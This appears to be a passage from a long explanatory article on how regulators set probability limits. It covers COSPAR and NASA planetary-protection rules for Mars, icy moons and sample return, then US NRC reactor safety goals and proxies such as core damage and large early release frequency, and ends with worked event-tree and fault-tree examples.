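The new system sorts missions into five categories by where they are going and what they will do there. Category I covers bodies of no direct interest to the study of life's origins. Category II covers bodies of interest where the chance of harmful contamination is only "remote". Where that chance is "significant", as on Mars, flybys and orbiters are in Category III and landers are in Category IV. Category V covers anything that returns to Earth. Each category has its own list of measures, such as clean-room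 assembly or a trajectory that avoids the planet if the spacecraft fails. The National Academies report that their advisers then largely stopped estimating growth and the other factors and instead advised NASA on each mission's category.

"Remote" and "significant" still express probabilities. COSPAR's current policy (2026) defines a chance as remote if Earth organisms could not replicate anywhere on the body, or if there is "a very low likelihood of transfer" to a place where they could. A chance is significant if such places exist and there is "some likelihood of transfer" to them. Scientists decide by consensus which description fits. The argument for such vague terms is that experts who cannot tell a probability of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 billion can still agree that Mars needs more protection than Jupiter's volcanic moon Io.

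### The 1992 argument against calculating

In 1990, with new Mars landers planned, NASA asked for another review. The chapter *Assessment of the 1978 Report* in the resulting National Academies report of 1992 gives the reasons for abandoning the calculation. Contributors to a recent NASA workshop had judged growth to be even less likely than the 1978 values implied, because liquid water was so improbable. The reviewers agreed, but saw no use in further estimates, which they called "purely subjective" without better data. Laboratory tests could show how well microbes survive the journey, but finding out whether liquid water exists near the Martian surface, and for how long, might require measurements on Mars or returned samples, and even those might not settle the matter.

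The reviewers also worked through an example using the 1978 value for growth at the surface, 1 in 10 billion. They put the chance that an organism survives the vacuum, temperatures and ultraviolet light of the journey at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and the chance that it gets off the lander at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a chance of contamination of about 1 in 100 trillion per organism. A lander could carry almost 100 billion organisms, or 100,000 per square centimetre on a spacecraft with a surface of 100 square metres, and still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000.

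The reviewers thought this showed that multiplying so many uncertain numbers was futile. The result is indeed uncertain, since the least favourable values in their own ranges raise it tenfold. But the example also supports the conclusion that, if the 1978 value is even roughly right, growth would hardly matter on a spacecraft over three million times dirtier per square metre than Viking's limit of 300 spores. The reviewers agreed, calling the probability of growth "so small as to be of no consequence".

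The two positions are compatible, because someone can be confident that a probability is below some level without knowing its value. But the equation needs only an upper bound to show that a mission is safe enough. The reviewers declined to state an upper bound, and so avoided having to defend it.

The reviewers were now more worried that microbes from Earth, even dead ones, could ruin a search for life, because instruments had become sensitive enough to detect single cells. The number of organisms aboard measures this risk fairly directly, and the probability of growth is irrelevant to it. The reviewers therefore recommended that landers looking for living organisms undergo at least Viking's level of sterilization. Other landers needed only the clean-room assembly and cleaning that Viking had received before it was heated. The reviewers also warned against looking for life at any site where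 an unsterilized spacecraft had already landed. COSPAR adopted the distinction between the two kinds of lander in 1994.

### The growth estimate inside the cleanliness limits

COSPAR's current limits for an ordinary Mars lander are 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre, and 500,000 spores in all. A lander that enters a "special region", where Earth organisms might be able to replicate, may have only 30 on its surfaces. These figures replaced the calculation, but the National Research Council pointed out that a fixed level of cleanliness, combined with any limit on contamination, still assumes a value for growth. Rearranging the formula gives that value:

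implied probability of growth = tolerated probability ÷ permitted organisms

| Surface limit | If one lander uses the whole 1 in 1,000 | If ten landers share it |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 spores (ordinary sites) | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10 billion |
| 30 spores (special regions) | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in a million |

These are the highest growth probabilities at which a lander carrying as many spores as its limit allows would stay within its share of the total, assuming that every spore survives and escapes. Whatever the total, the limits imply that growth is 10,000 times more likely in a special region than elsewhere. That factor comes from Viking's heat treatment, not from the difference between dry and damp ground on Mars.

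The rules for orbiters make a similar assumption, that a crash is unlikely to contaminate Mars. Unless an orbiter is as clean as an ordinary lander, it may have up to a 1 percent chance of hitting Mars in its first 20 years and up to 5 percent in the following 30. COSPAR's 1964 limit on the chance of impact was 3 in 100,000 over about a decade. If a spacecraft has a 5 percent chance of crashing, the chance of contamination stays within 1 in 1,000 only if a crash has at most a 2 percent chance of contaminating the planet. Sagan and Coleman had assumed that an unsterilized spacecraft would certainly contaminate it.

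COSPAR attributes its spore limits to a long effort to establish "a probability of 1 x 10-4 of suitable growth conditions at Mars". But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars has any place where Earth organisms could grow, the chance of contamination cannot exceed 1 in 10,000 however many spores land, so the figure gives no reason to limit the number to 300,000. Viking carried that many spores before heating, and the 1992 report recommended the same number while telling NASA to abandon the calculation.

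The main advantage of a fixed limit is that technicians can check it before launch. They swab the spacecraft, heat the samples to 80°C for 15 minutes and count what grows in 72 hours. The result does not depend on forecasts about the mission. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA lost contact with its Mars orbiter MAVEN on 6 December 2025. Because MAVEN had met the rules by being clean enough, its compliance did not depend on how long it would stay in orbit.

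But the count relies on culturing, which can miss as many as 99 percent of the microbes in a population, so a lander at the limit might carry 100 times as many organisms as were counted. The highest growth probability acceptable under the rules would then be 100 times lower.

The argument about growth on Mars continued after the probability of growth was removed from the equation. In 2006 the National Research Council recommended treating all of Mars as a special region until scientists could identify the parts that were not. This could have undone the relaxation of 1992 and brought back strict sterilization for every lander. NASA and COSPAR instead tried to define special regions more precisely. Under the current definition, Earth organisms can replicate only where the temperature is above −28°C and the water activity, a measure of how much water is available to living things, is above 0.5.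 Scientists can debate these limits with evidence from laboratories and from Mars, which is an improvement on debating a growth probability of 1 in 10 billion. But they still have to judge how likely a landing site is to have an undiscovered damp patch.

Under the fixed limits, COSPAR also no longer divides a total allowance among countries, and each lander has the same limit however many others fly. Twenty landers at the limit would bring 10 million spores to Mars, enough to use up the old total allowance of 1 in 1,000 even if each spore had only a 1 in 10 billion chance of growing.

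On balance, it was reasonable to stop requiring every mission to calculate a probability that depended on such an uncertain factor. A spore limit is easier to apply and harder to manipulate. But COSPAR could have published the growth probability used to set its limits, so that anyone with new evidence about Martian water could argue for a specific change to them.

### Oceans under ice

In the mid-1990s scientists found evidence of an ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. A committee advising NASA could not agree on how to extend the Mars categories to Europa. No Europa lander existed whose cleanliness could serve as a standard, as Viking's had for Mars. In 2000 the committee recommended a numeric limit, with two members dissenting. NASA accepted it, and COSPAR's policy came to require that the probability of introducing a single viable organism into such an ocean be below 1 in 10,000.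 The National Academies later described the approach as "retrograde", because COSPAR had already abandoned it elsewhere. COSPAR nevertheless extended the approach to other icy bodies.

A new committee reviewed the method in 2012 and quickly agreed that it was not scientifically defensible. The committee proposed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, similar to one that COSPAR already used for samples from asteroids, comets and small moons. The six questions in that earlier tree include whether the body has never had liquid water, whether radiation has sterilized it, and whether similar material already reaches Earth in meteorites. A "yes" to any of the six exempts the sample from containment.

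Yes-or-no questions avoid multiplying doubtful numbers, and they prevent an optimistic guess about one factor from offsetting a bad value for another. But each answer depends on a threshold. COSPAR asks what "the preponderance of scientific evidence" indicates. If that means "more likely than not", a panel that is 60 percent sure a comet never had liquid water could answer "yes" and exempt the sample, and its answer would not show the 40 percent chance that it was wrong.

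NASA and COSPAR did not adopt the 2012 proposal. NASA never sent a formal written reply, so nobody outside the agency could assess its objections. In January 2026 COSPAR published a new policy that keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000 and applies it to all "icy worlds", meaning nearly round bodies whose outer layer is mostly ice. The limit covers 1,000 years from the start of this century, and COSPAR cites the 2012 report, among other sources, for that period.

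The new policy partly avoids the problem of growth by limiting the probability of an earlier event. Mission planners first estimate the chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28°C, the temperature below which no known Earth organism can replicate. Suppose an orbiter has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a moon, and debris from a crash has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sinking into ice above that temperature within the period. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000, so the mission qualifies for Category II and avoids most of the biological requirements.

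If the chance of sinking were 1 in 20 instead, the product would be 5 in 10,000, which is over the limit. The mission would then have to show that live organisms are unlikely to arrive with the debris. If the chance that any survived the journey and the crash were only 1 in 10, the product would fall to 5 in 100,000, which is within the limit.

For Ganymede, another moon of Jupiter, scientists working on the European orbiter JUICE calculated that debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach warm ice under a range of crash conditions. The calculation depends on how ice moves, which is much better understood than how microbes might grow there. Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus are harder cases because they may have water near the surface. COSPAR expects missions there to need measures such as reducing the number of microbes on the spacecraft, and asks them to consider whether organisms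 could survive and multiply, so the probability of growth still has some role.

### Samples brought to Earth

Material brought back from Mars could in principle harm life on Earth, so the rules for it are stricter. A 1997 report to NASA recommended keeping samples in strict containment until tests showed they were safe, and a 2009 review largely endorsed this. COSPAR now requires missions to "break the chain of contact", which means sterilizing or containing everything that has touched Mars. COSPAR also absolutely prohibits a destructive crash on return. If the containment seems compromised and the crew or controllers cannot sterilize the sample, the spacecraft must not come back.

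The policy gives no probability for any of this. But engineers cannot work out from an absolute prohibition when a design is good enough, just as they could not from NASA's 1959 order to sterilize everything. Mission planners have therefore used a limit of 1 in a million on the chance of releasing an unsterilized Martian particle into Earth's environment. They originally applied it to particles at least 0.2 micrometres across, about the size of the smallest known bacteria. In 2012 a study group of the European Science Foundation kept the probability but reduced the size to 0.01 micrometres, to include viruses and other particles that carry genes between microbes.

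The limit of 1 in a million treats any release as the harm, much as the icy-worlds rule treats the arrival of an organism in warm ice as the harm. It could not have been derived from the danger of Martian organisms, since nobody knows whether any exist. If the sample had a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding living organisms, and such organisms had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to spread on Earth, a mission at the limit would have a 1 in a trillion chance of starting an outbreak. If both were certain, the chance would be 1 in a million. Engineers can work on preventing a release without knowing which figure is closer to the truth.

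In January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing Mars Sample Return programme, leaving no funded way to bring the Perseverance rover's samples to Earth.

### A calculated limit returns for Mars

COSPAR never removed probabilities from its policy entirely. The 2026 version keeps a default limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of contaminating a planet, which applies where no other number does. COSPAR's guidance is voluntary, but NASA makes its own rules binding on its missions. Its 2021 procedural requirements, *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions*, list an expiry date of 24 September 2026. NASA added a technical standard in August 2022, which it said closed a gap left when it cancelled its earlier rules (NASA 2022), and a new handbook in January 2025.

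In September 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered a return to what he called the original limit, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination per mission. The journalist Cowing (2026) published the text in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. In it, Isaacman criticizes "prescriptive bioburden rules" and calls for models of how microbes escape, travel and survive. Missions looking for life keep their existing requirements.

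Isaacman wrote that COSPAR had simply based the number on the limits of dry-heat sterilization in the 1960s. That describes Jaffe's reasoning in 1962, but COSPAR's study group worked from Sagan and Coleman's analysis. COSPAR's 1964 limit also applied to the chance that a lander carried even one viable organism, whereas the directive limits the chance of exposing a planet to organisms that could survive and multiply there. If each organism had a 1 in a million chance of growing, the value used for Viking, a lander could release 100 organisms and still meet the directive's limit. The 1964 limit was a million times stricter, allowing an average of about one organism per 10,000 landers.

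COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a similar change on 29 September (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). Missions to Mars could either meet the fixed limits or calculate a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. The proposal still needed approval from COSPAR's Bureau.

Human missions are one reason to want an alternative to counting spores. People carry trillions of microbes, and COSPAR accepts that a crew working on the surface cannot keep everything inside closed systems. If each escaped organism had a 1 in 10 billion chance of growing, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow a million organisms to escape. If that chance were 1 in a million, the same limit would allow only 100.

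For robotic landers, too, the effect of the change depends on the value assumed for growth. With the 1992 reviewers' figure of 1 in 100 trillion per organism, a lander could carry 10 billion organisms. If only 1 percent of them show up in a spore count, that is still 200 times the current limit of 500,000 spores. With the same survival and release factors but Viking's growth value, the lander could carry only a million organisms, or 10,000 countable spores, which is 50 times stricter than the current limit. A mission free to choose between the two routes would presumably take the easier one, so the option can only loosen the rules.

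NASA has assigned a team called M-FORCE to revise these inputs. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) says the team will reassess the probabilities of release, survival and growth using more than 60 years of data. Its members include microbiologists, planetary scientists and a law professor. *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) reports that they met in Cleveland in October and planned to send findings to the administrator within weeks. NASA's wider recommendations were due in December 2026. Decades of weather and surface data should improve estimates of how far dust carries microbes and how fast sunlight kills them. The data are less useful for small wet habitats that no spacecraft has visited, which is where the 1992 reviewers thought the calculation failed.

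Neither NASA's directive nor the panel's announcement includes a limit for all missions together. Ten missions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, would reach COSPAR's old total limit of 1 in 1,000, and a hundred would bring the combined chance to about 1 percent.

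## How nuclear regulators replaced their goals with quantities easier to calculate

To compare a plant with the NRC's 1986 health objectives, an analyst has to predict how the core would melt, what would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would leave in time. By 1997 the agency's staff were proposing to judge plants instead by two numbers that can be calculated without predicting what happens outside the containment building.

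The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had suggested in May 1987 how to connect the health objectives to the machinery. According to the NRC history, it arranged the goals in a hierarchy, with the Commission's two qualitative goals at the top. The levels below, slightly simplified, were these:

| Level | Yearly figure | What analysts must predict | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
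| Health objectives | 5 in 10 million for prompt death, 2 in a million for cancer death | Everything below, plus weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation | Lost land, and how many people are at risk |
| Large release | 1 in a million | Everything below, plus the behaviour of melted fuel and the containment | Where people live and whether they escape |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Equipment failures, operators' errors and outside events | Whether anything escapes |

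Analysts calculate the quantities in the table from the bottom row up. *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), notes that each stage of the calculation introduces new sources of uncertainty. An analyst who stops at an early stage therefore gets a less uncertain number, but it measures something further from the harm. Suppose two reactors each suffer core damage once in 10,000 years, but the containment fails in one accident out of ten at the first and in one out of two at the second. The second reactor releases radioactivity five times as often, even though both have the same core damage frequency.

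The committee also wanted an objective for how well owners run their plants, since existing methods mostly analysed the design. Nobody developed one. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but thought it impossible to quantify in the same way.

The levels did not quite fit together, either. The committee wanted fewer than one core melt in ten to lead to a large release, which gives

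0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, ten times the frequency allowed for a large release one level up. In June 1990 the commissioners told their staff to keep the lower objectives consistent with the large-release figure. Yet the same memorandum, which Chilk (1990) issued as *SECY-89-102* on their behalf, endorsed 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark for core damage and accepted the one-in-ten figure for new designs. The two are consistent only if a new design has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000. EPRI and General Electric had set themselves that target, and the commissioners applauded it but refused to base any requirement on it.

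### The attempt to define a large release

The 1986 policy included a guideline that a "large release" should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, but the staff still had to define the term. In 1989 they suggested defining it as any release that could kill someone outside the plant soon after the accident. The commissioners replied in 1990 that the guideline was stricter than the health objectives but "within an order of magnitude" of them, and that it was simple and widely accepted. They asked for a new definition based on the release itself that didn't depend on the characteristics of any particular site.

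An NRC staff paper lists several candidate definitions, including a dose of 25 rem to a person at the site boundary, a much higher dose that would be fatal, and a percentage of the radioactive material in the core. The staff chose the amount of radioactive material, still to be calculated, whose release could cause at least one prompt death at a representative site. The commissioners approved this approach in 1991. They also wanted the definition to be simple, apply to many kinds of plant, make sense to the public and not accidentally create a stricter policy.

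By May 1992 the staff had found these conditions "impossible to satisfy", according to ACRS's *Definition of a Large Release for Use with the Safety Goal Policy* (1992). The health effects depended in complicated ways on the plant and the course of the accident. A release just big enough to kill one person also corresponded to a risk far below the health objectives. The prompt-death objective limits the average risk to people within a mile, so the comparison is

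average yearly risk = frequency of the release × share of neighbours it kills

If 1,000 people live within a mile and a release kills one of them, a release frequency of 1 in a million gives each an average risk of 1 in a billion. That is 500 times lower than the objective of 5 in 10 million. At that frequency, the release would have to kill half of the neighbours to match the objective, and 5 percent to come within a factor of ten of it, as the commissioners had assumed it would.

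The staff tried defining a large release in words, as one that followed severe core damage, a break in the reactor's cooling system and an early failure or bypass of the containment. The committee agreed to a trial. But in May 1993 the staff concluded that, with the limit at 1 in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and asked to stop work on one. The commissioners agreed in June.

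The committee supported this decision by arguing that a definition stricter than the health objectives would replace them, and one that matched them would be redundant. This argument holds only if the goals should cover nothing but deaths. The Commission had proposed the guideline in 1986 to make sure that containment buildings worked reliably, and a release that kills nobody can still make a district uninhabitable. Dropping the guideline because it was stricter than two limits on deaths removed the only number in the policy that might have restrained such releases.

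### Large early release frequency

The replacement came from the industry, in a 1995 EPRI guide for utilities that introduced the term "large early release frequency". The term covered accidents in which the containment fails no later than four hours after melted fuel breaks through the reactor vessel, and badly enough to release its contents within an hour. It also covered core damage accidents in which radioactivity bypasses the containment. In both cases the release had to be "unscrubbed", meaning that water or other means had not removed much of the radioactive material on its way out.

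The NRC's staff adopted the term in 1997 with a looser definition. They counted a significant release that happens before people nearby can evacuate and that could therefore cause prompt health effects. This time they worked backwards from the prompt-death objective:

permitted frequency = objective ÷ chance that the release kills an average neighbour

0.0000005 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 0.000017

The result is about 1 in 60,000 per reactor-year, which the staff rounded down to 1 in 100,000. The 3 percent chance of death comes from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia. According to *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), it is the highest value for any early release in that study, and the calculation assumes that every large early release would be as bad, which White calls extremely conservative. The 3 percent figure is also specific to Surry, so data from another plant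 would probably give a different limit.

A similar calculation links core damage to cancer deaths. In the Surry study, the worst accidents gave people in the area an average 4 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer caused by the accident. Dividing the cancer objective of 2 in a million by 0.004 gives 1 in 2,000, so the objective would allow core damage five times as often as the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 does. The benchmark had been in use since the proposals of 1980 and did not come from this calculation. The staff later showed that it was strict enough to meet the objective.

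Both calculations use American death rates from decades ago. White reports that the rate of accidental death rose from 5 in 10,000 in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, mostly because of drug overdoses, while the cancer death rate fell from 2 in 1,000 in 1999 to 1.4 in 1,000 in 2022. If the NRC updated its figures, it would allow reactors to pose 30 percent less cancer risk but about a third more risk of prompt death, because more Americans were dying of overdoses. White suggests leaving overdoses out because they may not be accidents to which people are "generally exposed".

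Newer studies have changed the estimated chance that a release causes prompt death far more than changes in death rates have changed the objective. After the Surry study, the NRC ran detailed simulations of selected severe accidents at three plants, including Surry. In the simulations, the fuel melted more slowly than earlier analysts had assumed, which gave people more time to leave. For one plant, EPRI uses 1.5 in a million as the chance that the worst release would promptly kill a neighbour. With that value, a plant that had a large early release once in 100,000 years would be more than 20,000 times safer than the prompt-death objective requires. EPRI concludes that large early release frequency "may not be a very meaningful risk metric".

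EPRI's members would benefit from looser limits, and the simulations covered only selected accidents and assumed that evacuation would mostly work. But if the result is even roughly right, prompt deaths are now the wrong basis for the main measure of a release, because people who have time to leave still lose their homes.

### Judging changes to a plant

The two proxies matter most when someone wants to change a plant or its rules. In guidance drafted in 1997, the staff expected an owner whose plant had a core damage frequency above 1 in 10,000, or a large early release frequency above 1 in 100,000, to propose only changes that lowered that figure or left it the same. For example, testing an emergency pump less often might raise the core damage frequency by 1 in a million. The staff could consider that change at a plant with a frequency of 4 in 100,000, but at a plant with a frequency of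 12 in 100,000, the owner would need to offset the increase with an improvement elsewhere.

Managers were to pay closer attention to large early release frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The staff said this preserved the intent of the large-release guideline they had abandoned.

The NRC also uses core damage frequency to decide whether to order improvements at a plant. Under its Backfit Rule, the agency may order an improvement beyond the legal minimum of safety only if it would substantially increase protection and justify its cost. The staff treat a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 as clearly substantial. If a plant's total is 5 in 100,000, even an improvement that prevented every core damage accident would fall short of that. The staff would need to base their case on a smaller reduction or on weaknesses in the containment.

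The same numbers can support either looser or tighter regulation. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) describes a workshop the previous November at which each side feared one of these uses. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, expected the agency to use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted that the underlying risk assessments were valid. Industry representatives objected that turning the proxies into full goals would create a new and much stricter standard. The agency's staff partly agreed with the industry, because a core damage limit of 1 in 10,000 could be more restrictive than the health objectives at most plants.

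### The legal status of the numbers

A US reactor does not break the law by exceeding any of these figures. In the 1990 memorandum, the commissioners wrote that risk estimates were still too uncertain for such objectives to serve as "licensing standards or requirements", even though a sample of plants had met the health objectives with room to spare. They said this margin "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations".

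The law instead requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC must ensure whatever it costs. The commissioners said that adequate protection was a judgement to be made for each plant and site, and that it needed no general definition. They presume that a plant has adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, though they can grant exemptions if the owner ensures safety by other means. Safety goals guide the staff on "how far to go" in proposing improvements beyond adequate protection, where the NRC does consider cost.

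As a result, a plant with an estimated core damage frequency of 1 in 5,000 can operate legally if it complies with every rule, while one with an estimate of 1 in a million can be in violation because of a missed inspection. This protects the public from an owner who would use a flattering estimate to escape the rules. It also means nobody outside the agency can tell how much risk "adequate protection" permits.

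The ACRS proposed two ways to connect the numbers to the law. In 1989 it wanted the NRC to judge whether its regulations were good enough by checking whether the plants licensed under them, taken together, met the safety goals. In 1998 it suggested adding an upper limit to each goal. A plant above the limit would need immediate action, and one between the limit and the goal would need improvements worth their cost, much as in the committee's 1980 proposal. The staff replied that the Backfit Rule already created these three regions (above the limit, between the limit and the goal, and below the goal). The rule does create them, but it sets no number for the boundary between plants that need immediate action and plants that need only improvements worth their cost.

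The agency came close to rewriting the policy in 2001. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) contained the staff's draft, which added core damage at 1 in 10,000 and large early release at 1 in 100,000 as "useful" benchmarks and removed the undefined large release. At the commissioners' request, it also stated that "the safety goals are not limits, but goals". The draft said that any change that raised core damage or large early release frequencies should raise them only slightly. Otherwise, the NRC might approve a relaxation whose reversal would later count as a substantial improvement in safety.

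The commissioners had approved most of these changes the year before, but they rejected the finished text. They wanted a more significant revision once the agency had made more progress with its other work on risk. The agency never made that revision, so the 1986 statement still stands. It contains a large-release figure that the staff gave up trying to define in 1993, and it includes neither of the two figures the staff went on to use.

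### The missing goal for contaminated land

Both proxies also leave out lost land, because neither the ACRS in 1980 nor the Commission in 1986 set a goal for it. The agency did consider such losses when it compared costs and benefits. In 1985 a group of senior staff concluded that the price then placed on radiation exposure, $1,000 per person-rem, was high enough to cover property damage outside the plant as well as harm to health.

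That price has an odd effect when authorities close off contaminated land, because people who never return receive less radiation, and so the calculated dose falls as the closed area grows. Travers noted in 2000 that much of the dose from a large release comes from contaminated ground and food rather than the passing cloud. How much land people lose therefore depends heavily on the rule for letting them back. The risk studies of the time assumed that authorities would relocate anyone who would otherwise receive more than 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. A stricter rule would reduce cancer deaths but increase the amount of land lost, and only the deaths count towards the safety goals.

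In 1997 the staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land "can be a major societal impact" of a core damage accident. Three years later they advised against a numeric goal because their models predicted contamination poorly at long distances. They suggested stating instead that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. The commissioners rejected even that and asked for a promise to "consider the need to minimize" such impacts. The promise was included in the 2001 draft, which was later dropped.

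Poor models were a stronger reason to avoid a limit on square miles of lost land than to have no limit at all, because the NRC could have used a proxy, as it already had for deaths. It could have limited how often a plant releases more than a certain amount of long-lived radioactive caesium, early or late. As with large early releases, this would have required calculating only what escapes containment.

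After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, more than 100,000 people left their homes, but nobody died promptly from radiation. Much of the radioactivity escaped after the evacuation had begun, so the accident might not meet the NRC's definition of a large early release, in which case it would not be counted under the existing proxy.

In August 2012 the staff gave the commissioners three options: keep the existing treatment of economic losses, update the guidance for cost–benefit analysis, or explore broader changes, possibly including a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. The ACRS favoured exploring broader changes, although three members preferred updating the guidance because it would correct inconsistencies without disrupting the rules. In March 2013 the commissioners chose to update the guidance. They added that economic consequences should not be "equivalent in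 regulatory character" to adequate protection.

US reactor regulation therefore assigns a dollar value to lost land but sets no limit on the probability of losing it. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the surrounding region $200 billion. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so a filter that halved the chance would be worth up to $1 million a year in avoided losses to the region. If the filter cost more than that, the calculation would favour not installing it.

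### Part 53 and applicants' own metrics

Core damage and large early release are awkward measures for some reactors that companies now want to build. White points out that the calculation for large early releases assumed a reactor with 2,441 megawatts of thermal power. A microreactor of 5 megawatts contains several hundred times less radioactive material, so even its worst release would be much less deadly. Some designs also seal their fuel in small coated particles that retain most of the radioactivity. For such reactors, the old proxy could be far stricter than the health objectives.

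In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any type of reactor. In 2020 the agency endorsed an industry method that plots each family of accidents on a graph of frequency against dose, much as Farmer had proposed in 1967. The method also adds up the risk from all accidents and compares the total with the health objectives, which avoids the splitting loophole in Farmer's line. It counts risk per plant-year, which matters if an owner puts a dozen small reactors on one site.

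The staff's drafts of the new rules, known as Part 53, would have made the health objectives a condition of a licence for the first time. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, where White works, asked for a more flexible rule. White objects that applicants would have needed a detailed probabilistic risk assessment to show compliance, even if a simpler method could demonstrate that their reactor was safe.

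All four commissioners voted against the staff's version, for somewhat different reasons. Annie Caputo wanted to keep the health objectives as a gauge of safety, in line with the agency's earlier decisions. David Wright wanted applicants to choose a metric, which could be the health objectives, an existing proxy or something new. Christopher Hanson thought making the health objectives the only standard could be needlessly inflexible. Bradley Crowell observed that the older rules needed no overall limit on risk because applicants made the case for safety by meeting many detailed requirements.

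Crowell's observation is also the best argument for a binding number in Part 53. The new rules rely less on detailed requirements, so more depends on the overall measure of risk. In March 2024 the commissioners settled on a compromise in which an applicant must propose a "comprehensive" risk metric and show that the plant meets a corresponding objective "acceptable to the NRC". The proposed rule gave no figure for either. It drew 152 submissions containing 915 comments, according to NRC (2026). The final rule of 2026 lets applicants propose their own metrics.

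Part 53 thus requires every applicant to meet some overall measure of risk, which the older rules never did. But an applicant has an incentive to choose a measure that makes its design look safer. One company might limit how often its reactor releases a certain amount of iodine, and another might limit the radiation dose at its fence. White, who supports the flexible approach, warns that people could misrepresent or wrongly compare such figures unless applicants state the assumptions behind them. The NRC could reduce this problem by also asking each applicant to express its metric in terms of the health objectives, even if the result did not decide the licence.

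### The proposal to remove ALARA

In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA, the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" even when within the limits. An executive order of May 2025 had directed the agency to reconsider ALARA and the assumption behind it, that every dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

That assumption greatly affects calculated risks. In the NRC's simulation of a long power failure at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a person within 10 miles had a 9 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer as a result. When the analysts ignored doses below the natural background level, the chance fell to 7 in 10 million, about 130 times lower. If the lower figure is right, owners who spend money to reduce very small doses make people almost no safer. This is the main argument for removing the rule.

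The case for keeping ALARA is that nobody can rule out harm at low doses, because any extra cancers would be too few to detect among the ordinary ones. ALARA also requires only reasonable reductions, so cost is already considered. American nuclear workers may receive up to 5 rem a year, but under ALARA an employer whose staff receive 2 rem must still look for affordable ways to reduce the dose. Without ALARA or a replacement, that employer could let the dose rise to just under 5 rem.

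## How small probabilities are estimated and how the estimates compare with events

Core melts are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency at a single plant, so engineers calculate it from the frequencies of more common failures. Their main tool is the event tree, a diagram that starts with an initiating event, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works.

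Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once every ten years. Either of its two diesel generators can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 100.

| First generator | Second generator | Yearly frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | Core melts |

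The estimated frequency of a core melt is once in 100,000 years. Engineers estimate how often each generator fails by using a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If, out of 1,000 times a generator is needed, a dead battery stops it 4 times, a closed fuel valve 3 times and a maintenance error 3 times, the generator fails about 10 times.

The last row of the table assumes that the two generators fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that one in ten of each generator's failures has a cause that disables both, such as dirty fuel from a shared tank:

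both fail from the shared cause = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

both fail separately = 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081

core melt frequency = 0.1 × (0.001 + 0.000081) ≈ 0.000108

The frequency is then about 1 in 9,300 a year, eleven times the first estimate, although each generator is as reliable as before. Adding a third generator of the same kind would reduce the frequency to 1 in 10 million a year if failures were independent. If the third generator draws on the same tank, the frequency stays at about 1 in 10,000, so a second tank would be a better purchase.

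The initiating event can also be the shared cause of the backup failures. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. In the example, a flood that cut off outside power and disabled the backup generators once in 1,000 years would make a core melt about a hundred times as likely as estimated in the table.

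### The Reactor Safety Study

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that an official 1957 estimate of the probability of a major accident, about 1 in a million per reactor-year, came from a poll of experts. When the Atomic Energy Commission considered calculating this probability instead, Stephen Hanauer, one of its safety experts, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

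The agency began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of accident paths at two plants, estimated the frequency of those that mattered, and added them up. They concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

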